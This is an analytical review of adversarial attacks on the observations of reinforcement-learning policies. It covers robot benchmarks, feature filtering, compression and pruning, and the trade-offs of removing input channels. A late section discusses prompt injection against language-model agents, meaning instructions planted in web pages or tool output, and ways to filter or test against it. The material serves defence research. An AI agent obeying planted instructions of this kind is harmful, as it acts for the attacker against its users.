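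With the penalty, the order reverses, and the humanoid, which has by far the largest observation, loses least. Its return under attack varied a lot between episodes, and with a second version of the method it kept only 73 per cent, though this was still well above the hopper's 33 per cent and the walker's 46 per cent. The penalty also raised the humanoid's return without an attack, which Zhang and colleagues connect with how hard this robot is to train. A larger observation seems to leave more room for training to go wrong, but it did not stop the penalty from working.

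Small observations also offered no protection when Zhang and colleagues trained policies with DDPG, an algorithm whose policies always choose the same action for the same observation. Under attack, the return of a policy that balanced a pole using four numbers fell from 1,000 to 92, and the return of one that controlled an ant using 111 numbers fell from 1,487 to 142. Both lost about 90 per cent of their return, with attack budgets of 0.3 for the pole and 0.2 for the ant.

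*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows a similar reversal on a smaller scale. It applied one attack with a budget of 0.15 to both the hopper and the cheetah, a running robot with 17 numbers in its observation. Plain PPO kept 35 per cent of its return on the hopper and 27 per cent on the cheetah. Policies trained with Radial, a method that prepares them for the worst case, kept 64 per cent on the hopper and 85 per cent on the cheetah. In the same tests, a PGD attack with a budget of only about 0.02 left plain PPO with a return of 36 on the hopper, compared with 970 under the first attack. If both budgets use the same scale, the choice of attack affected the return more than a sevenfold difference in budget did.

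Comparing the walker and the cheetah, whose observations both have 17 numbers, makes the problem clearer. Andam and colleagues trained policies for these two robots and the hopper, using six methods meant to make the policies robust. The table gives the share of its unattacked return that each policy kept under its worst attack.

| Training method | Hopper (11 numbers, ε = 0.075) | Walker (17 numbers, ε = 0.05) | Cheetah (17 numbers, ε = 0.15) |
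|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (the penalty above) | 32% | 7% | 77% |
| Radial | 25% | 17% | 99% |
| SA-ATLA | 27% | 4% | 6% |
| PA-ATLA | 20% | 28% | 45% |
| WocaR-RL | 18% | 3% | −2% |
| Advis | 60% | 47% | 86% |

With the first method, the cheetah kept 77 per cent and the walker 7 per cent, even though the attacker could change the cheetah's observations three times as much. For the cheetah alone, the share kept ranged from almost nothing to almost everything depending on the training method. Differences this large would hide any effect of going from 11 to 17 numbers.

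Part of the explanation is physical. An episode ends early when the hopper or the walker falls over, so either robot can lose most of its reward through one bad step, while the cheetah can stumble and carry on. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found the cheetah more resilient. It still earned about 1,500 under gradient-based attacks of size 2.0, compared with about 2,500 without them. The paper attributes some of the cheetah's variability to its high-dimensional states and actions, but the walker's states and actions have the same number of dimensions.

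The budgets also make it harder to compare robots. Andam and colleagues use the customary budget for each robot to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, which helps when comparing training methods on one robot. But if earlier researchers chose each budget so that attacks were neither harmless nor overwhelming, they would have given smaller budgets to robots that are easier to attack, and the published results would understate the differences in vulnerability between robots.

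A single budget for all robots would not be entirely fair either, because the numbers within one observation are not equally sensitive. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) therefore calculates a separate budget for each number. On the hopper, policies trained to be robust tolerated larger changes to nearly every number than plain PPO did, even though the observation size was the same.

The attacker's training can also distort the comparison. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), victims train alongside an attacker that has to produce an entire false observation. On the ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, training worked well only with an added smoothness penalty. The paper suggests that without the penalty, the victim may be unable to cope with the attacker, or its responses may be too erratic for the attacker to learn. The penalty made less difference on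 the hopper and the walker, but those robots also face smaller perturbations, so the effect of the ant's larger observation can't be separated from the effect of its larger perturbations.

A cleaner test would keep the robot, the reward and the budget fixed and change only the observation. For example, experimenters could give the hopper two or ten copies of each sensor, and let the attacker alter the copies separately in one condition and only together in another. They would train a new victim and new attackers each time. This would separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effects of the information they carry and the attacker's freedom to change them. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this on the standard robots. Recent studies vary the training method, the attack or the budget, but keep each robot's usual observation.

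## Does withholding observations make a policy safer?

If observing more makes a policy easier to manipulate, a designer could make the policy safer by letting it observe less. We can't tell from the masked runner whether this works, because the runner was trained with the full observation and never faced an attacker trained against its masked version. Few studies run a fair test, which requires training a policy on the smaller observation, computing a new attack against that policy, and measuring its return with and without the attack.

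### Leaving out channels that outsiders can write to

The cheap-talk channel is the easiest case. Lu and colleagues point out that removing it makes the victim completely independent of the attacker. This holds however well the attacker adapts, because none of its messages arrive. The victim loses only whatever help the messages might have given. In Pendulum, even random messages helped.

Milder restrictions are less dependable. Allowing fewer possible messages limits the attacker, and an attacker with only one possible message has no influence. Hiding the state from the attacker has the same effect as allowing only one message, because a fixed function with no input always sends the same message. A constant message protects a finished policy only if it stays the same after training. Limiting the size of the numbers in the channel does not help against Lu and colleagues' attack, because their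 version of PPO rescales its inputs.

Lu and colleagues recommend that designers first use their knowledge of the task to filter out whatever an outsider might control. Such inputs are hard to identify in a camera image, where the pixels that show an interactive billboard may show a pedestrian a moment later. Automatic tests of relevance can also fail. A test that keeps informative inputs would keep the attacker's messages, because they depend on the state and therefore contain information about the task. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's method, which keeps inputs that respond to the robot's own actions, would probably keep them too, since the messages change whenever an action changes the state.

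The inputs a policy needs least may also be the least dangerous. Lu and colleagues' attacker did far more harm by perturbing the state itself, which a designer can't remove.

### Selecting features by their entropy

Singh, Bui and colleagues, in *Imposter Injection*, tried to find harmful inputs automatically. They added "imposter" features, which contain only random noise, to the observations of two simulated agents. Lunar Lander has to land a spacecraft and observes 8 numbers, and Bipedal Walker has to cross uneven ground and observes 24. The method treats the values of each input as a probability distribution and computes its entropy,

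H(X) = −Σᵢ P(xᵢ) log P(xᵢ),

which is high when the values are spread widely and evenly. A classifier then learns from labelled examples to separate imposters from genuine inputs, using each input's entropy and the average entropy of all inputs. Singh and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier and also two measures that compare pairs of inputs. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four classifiers.

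| Measure | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of single inputs | 91–97% | 93–98% |
| Joint entropy of pairs | 76–95% | 89–96% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs | 60–80% | 83–96% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. A rule that never flags anything is right 89 per cent of the time on Lunar Lander with one imposter among nine inputs, and 96 per cent on Bipedal Walker with one imposter. This rule does worse when there are more imposters, so the method's value depends on the mix of cases and on how often it flags a genuine input.

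The experiment provides little evidence about safety. Lunar Lander's mean return during training was 1.1 without imposters, 1.4 with one, −6.7 with two and −10.5 with three. A successful landing scores 200, so all four averages mostly reflect failed attempts. In Singh and colleagues' model, an imposter can also add its own reward or penalty, which could do harm without misleading the policy. They report how accurately the method recognises imposters but not how well the agents perform after it removes them, so both the gain and the loss in return are unknown.

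The attack was not adaptive either. An attacker who knew about the test could replay old readings from a genuine sensor, which would have the same spread of values and therefore the same entropy. A genuine sensor with unusually varied readings might also fail the test, and the policy would then lose useful information.

### Compressing the observation

Compression keeps every sensor connected but limits how much information the policy uses from each one. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) argues that ordinary policies tie their actions too closely to sensor readings, so noise in irrelevant parts of the state can disturb the policy. It adds an information bottleneck, an internal stage that passes on only limited information about the state.

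Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, apply the limit to whole sequences of observations. An encoder φ turns the state s into an internal description z, and the policy acts on z alone. A second network, m, predicts the next description z′ from the current description and action. The agent then trains on an adjusted reward,

r + λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)].

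On average, the bracket is minus the amount of information that the new observation adds to the agent's prediction. The agent's reward therefore falls by λ for each unit of information it could not predict, and training adjusts λ until the average amount of information meets a chosen limit. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, an observation that shifts the mean by one standard deviation adds half a natural unit of information, or about 0.72 bits.

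An agent can use fewer bits by predicting better or by behaving more predictably. In a driving simulation, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. Overtaking requires precise information about other cars, so it uses more bits.

On the two-legged walker, a policy limited to only 0.3 bits per observation earned a reward of 3,562. At the same limit, an older bottleneck method combined with a recurrent network earned 1,978, and two other methods earned around 530. Eysenbach and colleagues say that policies that use few bits often earn less on the task they trained for. They consider this the main drawback of such policies and probably unavoidable.

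Eysenbach and colleagues tested observation attacks on an ant robot. At every time step, the attacker took three gradient steps to find a false observation that lowered the estimated value of the policy's action. Policies that used fewer bits of information earned more reward under attack. The attack was adaptive in the sense that the researchers computed it against each policy. But it used only three gradient steps and covered only one robot, and attackers that train against a victim can do much more damage than gradient attacks. The researchers do not claim that compression is the best way to make a policy robust.

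A limit on bits may not reliably protect a policy. The limit applies to the average over states the policy normally visits, while an attacker looks for unusual inputs to which the encoder may respond strongly. Even a policy that stays within the limit can lose much of its reward if an attacker changes a few important bits. In the inverted-signal example, the signal carries at most one bit, yet inverting it cuts a trusting agent's reward from 0.8 to 0.2. Compression keeps the bits that are most useful for the task, and falsifying those bits may do the most damage.

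A compressed policy can also cope better with missing observations, because it can use its own predictions instead. When Eysenbach and colleagues randomly dropped a large share of observations, their compressed policies received more reward than ordinary policies paired with a separately trained prediction model. A system that detects a suspicious reading could therefore discard it and rely on the policy's predictions for a while.

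They also proved a limit on how much return a policy can lose by ignoring all observations after the start, which would make it immune to later observation attacks. The loss is at most R√(C/2), where R is the largest possible return and C is the information the policy uses per episode, in nats. The bound is informative only if C is below 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, for the whole episode. At 0.3 bits per step and a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 21 nats, and the bound is more than three times the largest possible return.

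*Observations Meet Actions* (2025), which studies how policies generalise to new conditions, describes a similar trade-off in which strong compression improves robustness but may remove helpful heuristics, while weak compression risks overfitting. Designers can also discard detail from a trained policy's observations, for example by clipping extreme values or reducing precision. Mohan and colleagues include such methods in their survey of defences and conclude that no defence works universally.

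### What the pruning theorem guarantees

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Pedley and colleagues proved that this cannot worsen the network's certified robustness, meaning a limit on lost return that one can compute from the weights and that holds for every attack within the budget. Their limit is αcL̃ε, where α and c are the constants from their earlier bound and L̃ is an upper estimate of how sensitive the network is to its inputs. If no activation function has a slope above 1, L̃ is the product over all layers of

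min{‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁‖W‖_∞)}.

For a layer's weight matrix W, ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so it cannot increase L̃ or the bound.

Deleting an input has the same effect as pruning all its weights in the first layer. Pedley and colleagues do not discuss this case, but we can infer that deleting inputs from a trained network cannot raise the bound. Retraining the network afterwards can raise it, because the remaining weights may grow.

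But deleting an observation can make a policy less robust without raising the bound on its lost return, and a policy with a low bound can still earn little under attack. Suppose a network outputs the median of the three distance sensors described earlier, so that an attacker who controls one of them can only move the output between 2.0 and 2.1 metres. If the designer deletes the honest sensor that reads 2.0 by fixing its input at zero, the attacker can move the output anywhere between 0 and 2.1. The certified bound has not risen, but the policy has lost the redundancy that protected it. A network whose weights are all zero has a bound of zero. It loses nothing under attack because it ignores its observations, but it probably earns very little even when no one attacks it.

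The bound is also too loose to be useful here. Pedley and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and actions with a standard deviation of 0.1. With these settings and the usual budget for the hopper, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless L̃ is below about 0.01. A single hidden layer of 256 by 256 weights typically contributes a factor of about 14 to L̃ at the start of training.

### Pruned policies under attack

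Pedley and colleagues also pruned policies for three robots during training and measured their returns. For each robot they looked for a "sweet spot", the share of weights removed that gave the highest average of returns with and without an attack. They report up to 25 per cent higher certified robustness while keeping at least 95 per cent of the baseline's unattacked performance. However, their table gives measured returns under attack, not certified bounds. It compares removing the smallest weights with removing weights at random. An unpruned policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty scores 1.00.

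| Robot | Smallest weights: share removed | Unattacked return | Return under attack | Random weights: share removed | Unattacked return | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Cheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

These gains probably overstate the benefit of pruning. Each figure comes from the best of many pruning levels, chosen using the same five training runs that measured it, so chance inflates it. Pedley and colleagues call random pruning the least reliable method, yet on all three robots, at the levels chosen for it, it scored higher under attack than removing the smallest weights did. This would be expected if part of the gain came from picking the best of several noisy results.

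The paper is also inconsistent about where the sweet spots are. The main text puts the walker's at 30 to 50 per cent and says that its robustness collapses beyond 50 per cent, but in the detailed results for removing the smallest weights it is 70 per cent. The cheetah's is 50 to 70 per cent in the text and 90 per cent in those results. In 7 of 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, the worst training run did worse under attack than the unpruned baseline. Some of this is to be expected if the baseline is an average over runs, but the result does not support the paper's claim that the gains persist across runs.

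The attacks used each policy's own networks, so they were somewhat adaptive. None used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and Pedley and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks that change over time, which they leave to future work.

The experiments also don't test withholding, because a network can lose most of its weights and still use every input. Each of the hopper's 11 inputs starts with 256 connections to the first layer, and removing 90 per cent of those connections would leave about 26.

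### Training for robustness on the full observation

A designer can instead keep the whole observation and train the policy to withstand attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PPO with worst-case training, in which the policy maximises its return under the strongest attacker, and introduces a compromise called BAR-PPO. The table gives each method's return without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks, two of which train an attacker against the finished policy.

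| Robot | PPO: unattacked | PPO: attacked | Worst-case training: unattacked | Worst-case training: attacked | BAR-PPO: unattacked | BAR-PPO: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| Cheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

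Worst-case training made every robot more robust but reduced its return in the absence of an attack by between 32 and 72 per cent. Robustness can therefore trade off against ordinary performance even when the observation space stays the same, so finding such a trade-off does not show that the policy observes too much.

Li and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the way policies learn. Earlier theory assumes that the attacker can only present false states with the same best action as the true state. Under this assumption, some policy is optimal both with and without an attacker, but gradient training may not find it. The strongest attacker sharply lowers the value of fragile policies, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a better one. Training then stops at the mediocre policy because every small change makes the result worse. In a toy problem with two states and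 two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

BAR-PPO trains the policy against a less extreme attacker, which tries to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, whether or not the change lowers the return. The policy also learns from unattacked experience. Without an attack, BAR-PPO kept at least 93 per cent of plain PPO's return on every robot and exceeded it on two. Under attack, it did best of the three methods on all four robots. The results vary a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,192 for the walker under attack, but most of the gains over plain PPO are much larger than that.

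This theory does not cover an attacker who can make two states with different best actions look alike, as in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example. The protection from robust training also depends on which attacks designers prepare for. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that methods based only on smooth responses were inadequate against stronger attacks. Mohan and colleagues add that training with an attacker takes a lot of computation and may not protect against unfamiliar attacks.

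The same problem arises with adversarial policies. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, for example, lost to a new adversary. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) had the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so that the victim always faced something close to the best attack on its current policy. They proved that if policies are stored as tables, the average victim during training becomes nearly as hard to exploit as possible. In simulated robot sumo, they trained new attackers against the finished victims. These attackers did worse against victims trained this way, with no reduction in their observations, than against victims trained by self-play or with an attacker that learned at the same speed.

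None of these studies uses the same attack to compare a robustly trained policy that sees the full observation with a policy trained on a smaller one. The results for compression and BAR-PPO on the ant come from different attacks and budgets, so they do not show which approach is safer.

### Restricting what language-model agents read

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning observe text, including web pages and tool output. Other people write much of this text and can plant instructions in it, an attack known as prompt injection. The experiments above used simulated robots and simple games, so applying their results to these agents is an inference.

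Some of the text an agent reads resembles a cheap-talk channel. If a task requires only an article's main text, the agent doesn't need the page's hidden text, reader comments or metadata. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment on tool use, filtering out the irrelevant tag would have stopped the unnecessary web searches with little downside.

Most of a page is not like this. An agent that summarises reviews must read text written by strangers, so an attacker can write to the same channel that holds the information the agent needs. The designer could have a second model pick out the relevant passages, but an attacker could target that model too, because it also reads the planted text.

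A stricter method is to give the agent only a value in a fixed format. If the agent needs a price and a program gives it one of 1,000 possible prices, the page can convey at most about 10 bits and no instructions. The attacker can still lie about the price, but for any given task and history can choose among only 1,000 inputs, and a designer could in principle test the agent's response to each. However, the agent can no longer notice anything the format leaves out, such as a warning that the product is faulty.

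A controlled test would give the same model the same tasks and vary only what it reads. For each version of the input, the testers would need to measure how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often it follows planted instructions. An agent that no longer finds the right page will also follow fewer planted instructions, so the last figure alone could make a useless filter look safe. To avoid the two main weaknesses of the masking experiment, the testers would also have to train the agent separately for each version and adapt the planted text to each filter.

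### When removing a channel pays

Let V be how much more a policy earns with the channel than without it when nobody attacks, and L how much less it earns with the channel when someone does. If attacks occur in a fraction q of episodes, the channel gains V in the rest and loses L in those. Removing it pays if qL > (1 − q)V, or

q > V/(V + L).

If the channel has no ordinary value, as with cheap talk that carries no helpful messages, removing it is beneficial however rare attacks are. If the loss from an attack is 50 times the channel's normal value, removal is beneficial once attacks occur in more than about 2 per cent of episodes. In the inverted-signal example, V is 0.2 and L is 0.4, so the threshold is 1/3.

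The threshold depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts. For the running robot, it was about 27 per cent when the masked runner faced an adversary that had trained only against the unmasked one. If the attacker can use the most successful opponent tried against each runner, the threshold rises to about 79 per cent in the original study. In the reimplementation, L becomes negative, so masking is never worthwhile.

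A policy without the channel also has to outperform the best policy that keeps it, not just the existing one. The same formula can compare two policies with the same observation. On the ant, BAR-PPO scores 357 lower than plain PPO without an attack and 5,932 higher under attack, so it is the better choice if attacks occur in more than about 6 per cent of episodes. If a designer can train such a policy, L is much smaller than for plain PPO, and there is less reason to remove anything.

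Removing observations can make a policy easier to attack. If the attacker could not reach the removed inputs, the attacker now controls a larger share of what remains, and the policy may have lost readings that would have exposed a false one. Removing a channel therefore makes sense only if an attacker can alter it and the policy does not need it to check the others.

The fraction q is hard to estimate because attacks become more common once someone finds one that works. L is also uncertain because it depends on which attacks the testers find. A weak attack on either the policy with the channel or the one without it makes that policy look safer than it is, so testers should put the same effort into attacking both.
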